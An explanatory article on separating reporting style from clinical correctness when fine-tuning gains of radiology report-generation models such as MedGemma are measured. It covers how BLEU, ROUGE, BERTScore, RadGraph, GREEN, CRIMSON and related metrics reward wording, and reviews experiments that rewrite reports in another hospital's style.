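# Separating reporting style from correctness when fine-tuning gains are measured

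## What a fine-tuning gain can consist of

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on examples of one task or from one source. Developers usually measure its effect by giving the model the same test before and after, and the increase in score is the fine-tuning gain. When the output is text, such as a translation, a summary or a medical report, the score often comes from comparing it with a reference, a text a person wrote for the same case. A model can raise such a score by getting more things right or by learning to match the references' writing style. Researchers have tried to separate these two effects in translation, summarization, chat assistants and mathematical reasoning, but the problem is clearest in medicine, where hospitals differ in their writing habits and the standard scores compare a model's report with one radiologist's text.

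A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray dictates a short report for the doctor who ordered it. The report gives the reason for the examination (the indication), then describes what the image shows (the findings), and then states the conclusion in a line or two (the impression). Much of the research on automatic reporting uses a public collection called MIMIC-CXR. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Susano Pinto, Tschannen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 377,000 images from 228,000 examinations at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with the original free-text reports.

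Those reports serve as references largely because routine care already produced one for every examination. Having a panel of radiologists re-read each image and settle their disagreements would take a great deal of time. But each report reflects one reader's judgement, including any mistakes and omissions, and one department's writing style.

### The MedGemma scores

Google released MedGemma, a family of downloadable medical models, in 2025. The models that read images have about 4 billion or 27 billion parameters (4B and 27B). Google started from its general-purpose model Gemma 3 and pretrained them on medical images and text. It then post-trained them to produce instruction-tuned models, which answer requests. Post-training combined distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers.

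Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* gives RadGraph F1 scores for chest X-ray reports. This metric compares the clinical terms and relations in two reports, on a scale up to 100. The pretrained 4B model scores 29.5, and a version tuned for X-ray reports scores 30.3. The instruction-tuned models, which Google recommends for most applications, score only 21.9 (4B) and 21.3 (27B). Google attributes the lower scores to "differences in reporting style compared to the MIMIC ground truth reports" but reports no test of this explanation.

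The table lists each score with the model version that produced it, and adds the later MedGemma 1.5 and two of Google's general models. The last column is from a different task, in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about five common conditions in MIMIC-CXR images. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five conditions, and F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Model | RadGraph F1 on reports | Macro F1 on five conditions |
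|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, pretrained | 29.5 | not reported |
| MedGemma 4B, instruction-tuned | 21.9 | 88.9 |
| MedGemma 4B, instruction-tuned, then tuned on MIMIC-CXR reports | 30.3 | not reported |
| MedGemma 27B, pretrained (unreleased) | 27.0 | not reported |
| MedGemma 27B, instruction-tuned | 21.3 | 90.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B, instruction-tuned | 27.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.4 | 88.4 |
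| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.8 | 85.0 |

The pretrained model had already been trained on MIMIC-CXR data before this test. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh, Jaroensri and colleagues, 2025), Google used 231,483 training examples from MIMIC-CXR to adapt the image encoder, in pretraining, and in reinforcement learning. The team also chose among pretrained checkpoints (saved states of the model) partly by how well they generated chest X-ray reports. They scored the pretrained model because, in their account, RadGraph F1 is sensitive to reporting style, and the pretrained model could follow the style of MIMIC-CXR, while the post-trained one wrote more like Gemma 3.

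The size of the gain depends on the choice of starting point. The *MedGemma Technical Report* compares the fine-tuned score of 30.3 with an "out-of-box" score of 29.5, a gain of 0.8 points. But fine-tuning started from the instruction-tuned model, which scored 21.9. Measured from that score, the gain is 8.4 points, about ten times as large.

The model gained 8.4 points after training to complete the findings and impression from an image and the indication. Each training step adjusted its parameters to make the next piece of the radiologist's text more probable, whether that text named a disease or reflected the habits of a Boston department. The team made only one pass through the data, with very small steps, and the model had already seen MIMIC-CXR reports in earlier stages. This training seems unlikely to have taught the model much about X-rays, but it could well have brought back a style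 of writing that post-training had suppressed. The developers also say that report generation was their only task that strictly required training on example texts, "in order to capture the implicit reporting style".

All of this favours Google's explanation but doesn't prove it. Post-training may also have weakened the model's real ability to describe an image, which the tuning then restored, and the score would have changed in the same way.

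Sellergren and colleagues mark only the report-generation scores as coming from pretrained checkpoints, so the classification scores of 88.9 and 90.0 belong to the instruction-tuned models, which do poorly on RadGraph F1. Those models can evidently recognise common findings when asked about them by name. To write a report, a model must also decide unprompted which findings to mention, and give their location and severity. Without classification scores for the pretrained and fine-tuned versions, it is unclear whether they recognise more or fewer findings than the instruction-tuned models.

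Results from Google's next release strengthen the suspicion. In Sellergren, Gao, Mahvar and colleagues' *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the new instruction-tuned 4B model scores 5.3 points higher than its predecessor on RadGraph F1 but only 0.6 points higher on the five conditions. Its scores on two other chest X-ray classification tests change by +0.1 and −1.7. The two measures differ even more for Gemini 3 Flash, which scores 7.4 on RadGraph F1 and 88.4 on the conditions. Gemini 3 Pro scores lower on the conditions but nearly three times as high on RadGraph F1, so the ability to recognise these five findings can hardly explain the difference in RadGraph F1 between the two Gemini models.

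Two changes confound the comparison. MedGemma 1.5 was trained on 605,732 additional chest X-ray examples from an Indian hospital system, and its developers changed many of the prompts, noting that such changes sometimes had a significant effect. The published figures are also easy to misread. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* lists 27.0 for the older 27B model, close to the new 4B model's 27.2, but the 27.0 comes from the unreleased pretrained checkpoint. The instruction-tuned 27B model, which is the proper counterpart, scored 21.3.

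There is little human evaluation of these versions. One radiologist, who knew which report came from the model, compared reports by the pretrained 4B model with the originals and judged that 81% would have led to the same or a better clinical decision. Google published no such comparison for the instruction-tuned model. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) reports that, in a preliminary look at some outputs, the instruction-tuned 27B model was "more coherent and precise" than the pretrained checkpoint, the reverse of the RadGraph order. The paper gives no figures, and since Google lists the pretrained 27B model as unreleased, the comparison may have been between models of different sizes.

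### Content, style and reporting convention

Suppose two radiologists in different hospitals read the same X-ray. These are invented reports, but ordinary ones.

> **Hospital A.** The heart is mildly enlarged. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. No focal consolidation.

> **Hospital B.** Mild cardiomegaly. Small L effusion.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, a pneumothorax is air in the same space, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia. Content is the set of claims a writer makes about the case: which findings are present or absent, where they are, and how severe and certain they are. In both reports, the content is a slightly enlarged heart and a little fluid on the left. Style is how the writer expresses the content, including wording, order, length, headings, abbreviations and formatting. "The heart is mildly enlarged"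 and "Mild cardiomegaly" differ only in style. If Hospital B's radiologist had written "Small R effusion", that single letter would have changed the content by placing the fluid on the right.

The two sentences that begin with "No" are harder to classify. Hospital A lists the important findings that are absent, while Hospital B mentions only what is abnormal. This is a reporting convention, a habit of a hospital, department or individual writer about what to report and how. Such a convention can affect both style and content. Conventions also differ between countries. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, Yang, Xu, Sellergren and colleagues (2024) chose not to compute automated scores for reports from an Indian hospital, because metrics such as RadGraph F1 had been trained on US-style MIMIC-CXR reports and could not handle the Indian format.

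What an omission means in a radiology report depends on the reporting style. Where everyone lists only abnormalities, leaving out pneumothorax means that there is none. Where radiologists normally list absent findings too, the same omission may mean that nobody checked.

Hedging raises a similar difficulty. "Possible small effusion" differs in content from "small effusion" if the radiologist was in doubt. But some radiologists write "possible" or "cannot exclude" almost by reflex, and a reader who does not know them cannot tell whether they were in doubt.

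An evaluator has to set a rule for both matters, and the choice can change the score substantially. The instruction-tuned MedGemma 4B model scores 88.9 on the five conditions, but 40.5 on another selection of MIMIC-CXR cases. The developers got the higher figure using labels that radiologists had reviewed, excluding every uncertain or missing one. They got the lower figure using the labels distributed with the dataset, counting uncertain and missing ones as absent. The cases also differ, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the labelling rule. Still, a rule that counts "possible effusion" as "no effusion" will mark a model wrong for reporting an effusion that the radiologist also suspected.

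Reports may also compare an image with earlier ones, as in "Small left effusion, unchanged". Whether a department routinely makes such comparisons is a matter of convention, but the fact that the fluid has stayed the same is content, and a treating doctor wants to know it. A model that receives only today's image cannot determine this from its input. If its training reports often contain the word "unchanged", fine-tuning will still teach it to write "unchanged", which will sometimes match the reference by chance. Steiner and colleagues addressed this by using another language model to remove mentions of prior X-rays from the reports. Google also removed statements about change over time from the reports it used to pretrain MedGemma 1.5.

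Real outputs can differ from the reference in both style and content, and a similarity score combines these differences into one number. In an X-ray example from the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the model described a large left pneumothorax and a possible nodule in the right upper lobe. The radiologist's impression was a moderately large hydropneumothorax, meaning air and fluid together, and multiple right lung nodules highly suspicious for metastases. The model wrote full sentences and the radiologist wrote fragments, which is a difference in style. The model also missed the fluid and reported one possible nodule instead of several probable metastases, which are differences in content.

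### Three parts of a gain

A fine-tuning gain can include better content, meaning that the trained model finds more of what is on the image, invents less, or locates and grades findings more accurately. It can also include a closer match in style, where the model makes the same observations as before but words and orders them more like the reference. The third possible part is familiarity with the form of answer the test requires, such as which sections to write, how long the answer should be, and whether to reply in a word or a paragraph.

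Familiarity with a task is easy to confuse with style because both affect the form of the output, but familiarity matters even in tests where nobody compares prose. A likely example is MedGemma 1.5's result on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images. The older 4B model, which had trained on SLAKE questions, scored 72.3 on word overlap with the expected answers, and the newer one scored 59.7. Google explains in the newer model's card (Hugging Face, *medgemma 1.5 4b it*) that the model was "less optimized for the SLAKE Q&A format". Accuracy also fell, from 87.6 to 82.8, on questions with a closed set of answers, where wording matters less. The format may therefore explain much of the fall in word overlap, but probably not all of it, and Google again reports no test of this explanation.

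A single gain can combine all three. When writing the diagnosis for a whole microscope slide, MedGemma 1.5 scores 49.4 for word overlap with the pathologist's text, while its predecessor scores 2.2. The newer model trained on 335,825 such slides, so it very probably learned to detect more in them. It also learned how pathologists phrase a diagnosis and that the test calls for a brief one, and part of its reinforcement learning used the same kind of overlap score as the reward. The two models score about the same, 69.8 and 70.0, on multiple-choice questions about small patches of tissue, an easier task in which phrasing doesn't affect the score.

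Some parts of a gain can also be negative. A model that picks up a department's phrasing along with its habit of writing "unchanged" may match the department's style more closely while its content gets worse, and the total score can still rise. To measure each part, an evaluator has to hold one fixed while another varies, which comparing scores before and after fine-tuning does not do.

A hospital choosing a model risks paying for a gain it can't use. If the 8.4 points that MedGemma gained from tuning are mostly Boston style, they are worth little to a hospital whose radiologists write differently, and the tuned model may miss as many effusions there as the untuned one. Matching local style is still a real benefit, because radiologists have less to rewrite and the doctors who read the reports find things where they expect them. Sellergren and colleagues list conformity to a specific reporting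 style first among their examples of why users might fine-tune MedGemma. A hospital can reasonably pay for that if it gets its evidence of correctness elsewhere.

The problem affects claims of progress. Google Research's launch announcement, *MedGemma*, presented the 30.3 as state-of-the-art performance in report generation. The best earlier result in its comparison was 30.0, from the model MedVersa. If a change of style can move the score by several points, a lead of 0.3 is very weak evidence that one model reads X-rays better. Style can also affect broader measures. Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* reported a rise from 59% to 62% in medical image interpretation, an average of seven scores that includes RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR reports. By the published numbers, RadGraph F1 accounts for nearly three tenths of the rise, and most of the rest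 comes from grading diabetic eye disease.

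## What the text metrics reward by construction

Whether a model can raise its score by changing only its style depends on how the metric works. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines most of the metrics used for radiology reports in one software package. The oldest come from machine translation and summarization and count the words that the generated report shares with the reference report. Newer ones compare numerical representations of words, or clinical findings that a program has extracted from both reports. The newest use a language model to look for errors. Four invented reports show how differently these metrics behave.

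> **Reference.** No focal consolidation. Small left pleural effusion.
>
> **Output A.** A small effusion is present on the left. The lungs are otherwise free of consolidation.
>
> **Output B.** No focal consolidation. Small right pleural effusion.
>
> **Output C.** No focal consolidation. No pleural effusion.

Output A is correct but differs from the reference in wording and order. Output B keeps the reference's style but puts the fluid on the wrong side. Output C also keeps the style but reports no fluid. A radiologist could sign A but would have to correct B and C.

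### Shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

The simplest overlap score, unigram F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The reference has seven words. A has fifteen words and shares four with the reference ("small", "effusion", "left" and "consolidation"), so it scores 8/22, or 0.36. B differs from the reference by one word and scores 6/7, or 0.86. Even C, which misses the only abnormality, scores 10/13, or 0.77.

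BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, also looks at sequences of words:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it. BP, the brevity penalty, equals e^(1 − r/c) when an output of c words is shorter than its reference of r words, and 1 otherwise. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a public leaderboard for X-ray reporting models, uses BLEU-2, which stops at two-word sequences. B shares six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU-2 is √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76. A shares no word pairs and scores 0, unless the software replaces zero counts with small positive ones.

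ROUGE is a family of summarization metrics. The version most common in radiology, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. For B that series has six words, and the score is again 0.86. For A it has two, such as "small … left", because A mentions the effusion before the consolidation. A's score is therefore 4/22, or 0.18. Swapping A's two sentences would raise the score to 0.27 without changing what A says about the patient.

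Length can matter far more than in this example. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a study of emergency patients, gives a median length of 5 words for the radiologists' reports and 275 for MedGemma's. If a 275-word report contained all five of the radiologist's words, its unigram F1 would still be only 10/280, or 0.04. A 19-word report, the median for Microsoft's model MAIRA-2, could reach 0.42. Fine-tuning that only shortened MedGemma's reports to 19 words would therefore raise their highest possible score more than tenfold. Length isn't purely a matter of style, since a longer report may also make more claims, but the extra words lower the score whether they are true, false or empty.

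Metrics that compare short word sequences also handle negation badly, as *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) pointed out. In "No focal consolidation, pneumothorax or pleural effusion", the word "effusion" comes six words after "No". BLEU usually compares sequences of at most four words, so none of them contains both "No" and "effusion".

### Similar words: BERTScore

BERTScore gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The metric then pairs each reference token xᵢ with the most similar output token x̂ⱼ and averages the similarities:

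Recall = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x̂ⱼ)

Precision is the same average taken over the output's tokens, and the final score is the F1 of the two. The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), also offers a version of the score that gives rare words more weight, because they are often better evidence that two sentences mean the same thing.

A does better here than under BLEU, since "free of consolidation" earns some credit against "no focal consolidation". But words like "is", "present" and "the" still lower its precision, because they have no close counterpart in the reference's clipped phrases. "Left" and "right" also tend to have similar vectors, because radiologists use them in the same contexts. B very probably scores higher than A. *AgentsEval* (2026) compared paraphrased reports with reports containing three inserted errors. It found more generally that embedding metrics such as BERTScore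 tolerated rewording better than word-overlap metrics did, but separated correct reports from incorrect ones only weakly.

### Extracted findings: CheXbert, RadGraph and RaTEScore

CheXbert is a language model that labels a report for 14 items, including consolidation, pleural effusion and support devices. It marks each as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Evaluators usually compare the labels of the two reports with an F1 score. If CheXbert labels the reports correctly, wording, order and length don't affect the score, so A matches the reference perfectly. B also matches perfectly because none of the 14 labels records the side, and only C loses credit. The labels also leave out size, position within the lung and every finding not on the list. A newer labeller, SRR-BERT, extends the list to 55 items.

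Style can still affect this comparison if CheXbert mislabels an unfamiliar phrase, and reporting convention can affect it if the evaluator distinguishes "absent" from "not mentioned". A related score, CheXbert similarity, measures the angle between two vectors, but published descriptions differ on what those vectors are. Zhang and colleagues describe vectors made of the 14 labels, whereas Xu and colleagues describe the internal vectors that CheXbert computes from the text. Internal vectors can contain more information than the 14 labels, so wording can affect that version of the score even when the labels match.

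RadGraph is a trained program that marks terms in a report as anatomy or observation, records whether each observation is present, absent or uncertain, and links related terms. RadGraph F1 measures how closely a report's graph matches the reference's. When the scheme is applied by hand, the reference has six terms and four links. B matches five of the terms and three of the links. A has five terms and three links, but only four terms and one link match. A loses credit for omitting "pleural", although a doctor would understand an effusion on a chest X-ray to be pleural. The original version of the metric averaged the F1 scores for terms and links, which gives 0.51 for A and 0.79 for B. C gets 0.47, so A, which is correct, scores only slightly higher than C, which denies the effusion. The program might mark some terms differently, but the gap between A and B is large.

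Later versions differ in how strictly they match terms and links. Xu and colleagues used three of them to score the same reports, generated by the model CheXagent on MIMIC-CXR, and got 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4. That 9.4-point range is wider than MedGemma's 8.4-point gain from fine-tuning, so scores from before and after tuning should be compared using the same version.

RaTEScore also extracts medical terms, but it compares them by vector similarity, so "cardiomegaly" can match "enlarged heart", and it gives more weight to terms that matter for diagnosis. This should narrow the gap between A and the reference. It may also narrow the gap for B if the vectors for the two sides are close. *CT-FineBench* (2026) inserted wrong locations and sizes into otherwise perfect CT reports, and the RaTEScore, RadGraph and BERTScore scores barely changed.

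### A weighted composite: RadCliQ

RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1 in a linear formula. Its developers chose the weights to predict how many errors radiologists had counted, so a lower score is better. ReXrank ranks models by the inverse of RadCliQ.

BLEU and RadGraph F1 favour B, BERTScore very probably does too, and the two reports tie on the 14 labels. A weighted sum of these scores could therefore rank A first only if it gave at least one of them a negative weight. Some developers have nevertheless rewarded models during training for improving RadCliQ's components.

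Xu and colleagues tested how well the metrics agree with radiologists' judgements. Radiologists marked the errors in 624 model-written reports, three for each of 208 X-ray examinations. The team then computed Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. A good metric should have a clearly negative τ with the number of errors. Among reports on the same examination, RadCliQ had a τ of −0.35 with significant problems of grammar and readability, but only −0.05 with false findings, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For findings in the wrong place, the error in Output B, the best metric reached only −0.07, also indistinguishable from zero. CheXbert's F1 did much better on omissions, the error in Output C, with a τ of −0.50.

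The same paper's comparison of report-writing models shows that the choice of metric can change which model ranks higher. On MIMIC-CXR findings, a baseline model trained only on MIMIC-CXR reports beat CheXagent, which was trained on 28 datasets, by 54.2 to 39.0 on BERTScore, but CheXagent led by 55.1 to 47.4 on the 14 CheXbert labels. The models differ in many other ways, but this is what one would expect if the baseline had learned more of the Boston style and recognised fewer of the findings.

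### Language models that count errors

An LLM judge is a language model that grades an output or counts its errors. GREEN, from 2024, has a model compare two reports, list the findings that match, and count clinically significant errors in six categories, such as missed findings and wrong locations. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

with 0 for a report that has no matched findings. A judge that understands both reports should give A the full score of 1. B has one significant error and, if the judge counts the absent consolidation as a match, one matched finding, so it scores 0.5. This is the first of these metrics to put A clearly ahead of B.

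Adding easy true statements to a report raises the ratio even if the errors remain. A report with one match and one error scores 0.5, but one with three matches and the same error scores 0.75. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier project in which GREEN, used as a training reward, favoured reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition.

CRIMSON, a metric by Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), leaves normal findings out altogether, because radiologists differ in which ones they mention. It gives each abnormal finding a weight w: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but not urgently, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. A matched finding earns

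credit = w × w / (w + E)

where E adds up the penalties for wrong details, at 0.5 for each significant one. The metric sums the credits, subtracts the weights of any false findings and divides by the total weight of the reference's findings. (A negative result goes through a further formula that keeps it above −1.) A scores 1. B scores w / (w + 0.5), which is 0.5 or 0.33 depending on whether the judge thinks a small effusion needs action. C scores 0, since the developers set the zero point at what an all-normal report would earn. One consequence of the formula is odd. If the reference's only finding is urgent, a report with the wrong side still scores 0.67, more than for the same mistake about a trivial finding.

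Dropping normal findings from the score removes one source of style differences, but some normal findings answer the doctor's question. If a patient has a scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung, "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in the report, and CRIMSON would not penalise a report for omitting it. Corbière and colleagues therefore keep normal findings in their metric, RadMatch, and grade them by the reason for the scan. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" here would be a critical error, but omitting a routine normal statement is not penalised, because they regard that as "house style". Fixed rules, not the language model, check which side of the body each finding is on.

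The table gives the results for the three outputs. The last five rows assume that the program or judge reads every sentence correctly, and RadGraph F1 comes from the hand annotation above.

| Metric | A: correct, reworded | B: wrong side | C: effusion denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram F1 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| BLEU-2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| F1 on 14 CheXbert labels | 1 | 1 | 0 |
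| RadGraph F1, original version | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| GREEN | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CRIMSON | 1 | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0 |
| RadMatch, significant errors (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### What training on a hospital's reports teaches

Fine-tuning on reports usually means training a model to predict the next token. Wu, Huang and Huang (2023), in *Token Imbalance Adaptation for Radiology Report Generation*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, as

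Loss = −Σ log p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁, image)

where yₗ is the token at position l in the radiologist's report. The loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to the words the radiologist actually used, and every token counts the same.

Suppose a model can already detect that a patient has a small effusion and no consolidation, but it can't distinguish left from right and hasn't learned the hospital's phrasing. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to "left" and 0.2 to each of the other six words in the reference, because the same findings could be expressed in many other ways. The total loss, using natural logarithms, is 10.3. Training on the hospital's reports then raises the six probabilities to 0.9 and lowers the loss to 1.3, although the probability of "left" is still 0.5. Learning the side perfectly, without the phrasing, would have lowered the original loss by only 0.7. Once the model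 has learned the phrasing, however, the side accounts for about half of the remaining loss, so further training could still improve the content.

Standard training gives no extra weight to the words that matter most to the patient. In an example from eye scans in *Weighting What Matters* (Weers, Rueckert and Menten, 2026), the standard loss counts "OCT image" for "OCT scan" as one wrong token, the same as "no drusen" for "multiple drusen" (deposits under the retina), although the first error is harmless and the second reverses the finding. They trained models with extra weight on keywords such as "no", "fluid" and "drusen". With the full training set, the F1 for the stage of macular degeneration rose from 0.48 to 0.57. With a tenth of the data, weighted training reached 0.49, about the same as standard training on the full set. The test set had only 86 reports, so small differences mean little,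 but the gain on the full set suggests that much of what standard training optimizes is wording. *LLM-RG4* (2024) similarly gives more weight to whole sentences in X-ray reports that contain a positive or uncertain diagnosis.

The imbalance is greatest in normal reports, where most tokens are boilerplate. When the image shows nothing unusual, the report lists what the radiologist looked for and didn't find, and that list is much the same for every patient. Many radiologists start from a template, and some hospital software fills in the normal findings before they begin. *Show, Describe and Conclude* (2020) lists stock sentences from a public collection of X-ray reports, including "the heart size is normal" and "no acute bony abnormality". *Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* found that reports on the same type of examination became more alike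 after a hospital introduced structured templates. A reader who knows the department and that the scan was normal could write most of such a report without seeing the image.

Counts from MIMIC-CXR support this. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) reports that 11.9% of 122,500 training reports have a findings section that exactly matches another report's. This counts only copies of whole sections, so stock sentences must be much more common. Wu and colleagues found that the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary makes up over 82% of all tokens in MIMIC-CXR and in a smaller collection from Indiana. That is weaker evidence, since a few common words dominate almost any text, and the common words here include "effusion". The diagnosis often depends on a small part of the text. When *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*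 (2026) removed the 10% of tokens that its method ranked as most important, the diagnostic change rate was 32.7%, compared with 16.4% when it removed random tokens.

A model can therefore get a low loss and a good overlap score by writing a fluent normal report for nearly every patient. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, found this in models that report on chest CT scans. The model with the best ROUGE-L, 0.388, had the worst F1 for detecting 18 findings, 0.097, and detected none of the rarest ones. The team's own system detects findings with a classifier, then has a language model write them up without training that model on the hospital's reports. Its ROUGE-L was lower, at 0.298, but its F1 was five times as high, at 0.486.

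Corbière and colleagues used the same normal report for every patient as a baseline. On MIMIC-CXR, this fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per case. Only three of the ten models they tested did significantly better, and the best had 2.08. On CT scans, the models did significantly worse than the fixed report in 38 of 41 tests, because they added more false findings than they recovered real ones. Some of those "false" findings may be real ones that the radiologist didn't mention. But the researchers calculate that on two of the four CT datasets, at least 43% of them would have to be real for even the best model to match the fixed report.

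### Stability and sensitivity

A metric for correctness needs two properties, both stated in *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation* (2026). The score should stay the same when someone rewords a report without changing its meaning, and it should fall clearly when the report loses an important fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, call these properties robustness and discrimination, and extend discrimination to errors of every kind. A metric needs both to rank reports by correctness, because any significant error must lower the score more than any harmless rewording does. With BLEU-2, rewording the reference as Output A lowers the score by the full 1.0, while moving the fluid to the wrong side lowers it by 0.24.

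Either property is easy to achieve alone. A metric that gives every report the same score is perfectly stable, and one that accepts only an exact copy of the reference catches every error. Real metrics can come close to these extremes. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, gave language models 200 pairs of reports with a significant error and 200 with only harmless differences. GPT-5.1 correctly classified 98.5% of the pairs with errors but only 42.5% of the harmless ones. A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 96.5% and 8.0%, so it flagged nearly every pair. CRIMSON was more balanced, at 75.0% and 80.5%.

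Whether a change to a report is harmless is a medical judgement. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests metrics on spine reports, treats replacing "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion" as a paraphrase, but standard spine terminology uses these terms for different conditions. Radiologists also disagree about severity. Corbière and colleagues had two radiologists mark errors in the same CT reports, and the τ between their counts was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones.

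The two weaknesses distort a fine-tuning gain in opposite directions. If a metric is unstable under rewording, a model that has learned only the hospital's phrasing will appear to have improved. This can also happen with an LLM judge that mistakes unfamiliar wording for errors, because it will count fewer errors once the wording is familiar. If a metric is insensitive to some errors, it will miss progress on those errors. For example, a model that had learned to tell left from right would gain nothing on the CheXbert labels. Many metrics have both weaknesses, so the content may have improved by more or less than the reported gain.

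## Rewriting experiments: the same findings in a different style

The most direct way to measure how much a metric depends on style is to rewrite a report without changing its findings and score it again. If the content is the same, style accounts for the whole change in score. Researchers can rewrite either the reference report or the model's output. Rewriting the reference shows how the model would have scored if the test reports had come from another hospital. Rewriting the output is closer to what fine-tuning does to a model's prose. Radiologists would take a long time to rewrite hundreds of reports, so most of these experiments use a language model, which may change more than the style.

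### Six hospitals rewritten in one style

For *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) collected 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. They focused on emergency departments and intensive care units. The Taiwanese radiologists abbreviate heavily ("Rt" for right, "r/o" for rule out), and the American ones write long reports with subsections. Automatic translation of the German reports left phrases such as "gastric tube subphrenically blanked out".

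The team gave GPT-4 each report along with one from MIMIC-CXR and asked it to rewrite the first in the style of the second. The rewrite served as a standardized reference, with the same findings as the original. The team then had GPT-4 add a few errors to the rewrite, for example by reversing a finding or changing its size or location, to simulate the output of a good but imperfect model trained on MIMIC-CXR. They used seven metrics to score each simulated output against both the original and the standardized reference. A metric that ignored style would give the same score both times, because the output's errors are the same in both comparisons.

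The outputs scored better on six of the seven metrics at every hospital when the reference was in MIMIC style. The table gives average scores against the original reference and then against the standardized one. The seventh metric, FineRadScore, uses GPT-4 to compare two reports line by line, and its score here is the number of lines that need correcting. The last column gives the average number of errors physicians counted.

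| Hospital | BLEU-2 | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 | FineRadScore (lower is better) | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.23 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.87 | 0.69 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.65 | 4.15 → 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Germany | 0.20 → 0.69 | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.66 | 4.60 → 4.35 | 3.65 |
| Lebanon | 0.25 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 3.73 → 3.65 | 3.15 |
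| Saudi Arabia | 0.13 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.69 | 3.60 → 3.33 | 2.38 |
| Taiwan | 0.17 → 0.72 | 0.41 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.40 → 0.69 | 4.80 → 4.47 | 3.60 |
| United States | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.44 → 0.71 | 4.88 → 4.58 | 4.05 |

The remaining two metrics, both versions of RadCliQ, also improved. In Australia, the newer version fell from 0.47 to −0.61 (lower is better).

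BLEU-2 against the original references is nearly twice as high in Lebanon as in Saudi Arabia, but the two hospitals are level when the standardized references are used. The Saudi outputs also had the lowest BLEU-2 and CheXbert similarity against the original references, so a comparison based on those scores would have ranked the simulated model worst there, even though physicians counted the fewest errors in those outputs.

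FineRadScore was the only metric without a statistically significant shift at any hospital. It still fell at all six, by an average of 0.24 lines, or about 6%. If the reference's style made no difference, the metric would fall at all six by chance one time in 64. With 40 reports per hospital and a strict correction for running 42 tests, the team was unlikely to detect a shift of that size at any single hospital. FineRadScore is therefore probably a little sensitive to the rewriting, though far less than the other metrics.

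### Agreement with physicians

An internist and a radiology resident each counted the errors in 120 outputs. Banerjee and colleagues compared these counts with the metrics using Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, with signs set so that positive values mean agreement. With the original references, ρ for FineRadScore ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 across the hospitals. With the standardized references, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.78. In the detailed results, ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in Saudi Arabia, although Banerjee and colleagues describe a rise at all sites. The largest rise, from 0.34 to 0.69, was in Germany, where the original references were machine translations.

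No other metric agreed with the physicians at every hospital, even after standardization. With 40 reports, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.31 to be distinguishable from zero, and most of the other metrics' correlations did not. BLEU-2 correlated negatively everywhere (−0.48 for Australia with the original references), so outputs with more errors tended to score better. Length may explain this, because a longer report gives GPT-4 more lines to corrupt and the output more words to share with the reference. In one Australian case, the reference was a single sentence about thickening around the airways. The output made one error, added several statements that nothing else was wrong, and scored 0.09. Another output had six errors, including a catheter on the wrong side and an invented pneumothorax, and scored 0.42.

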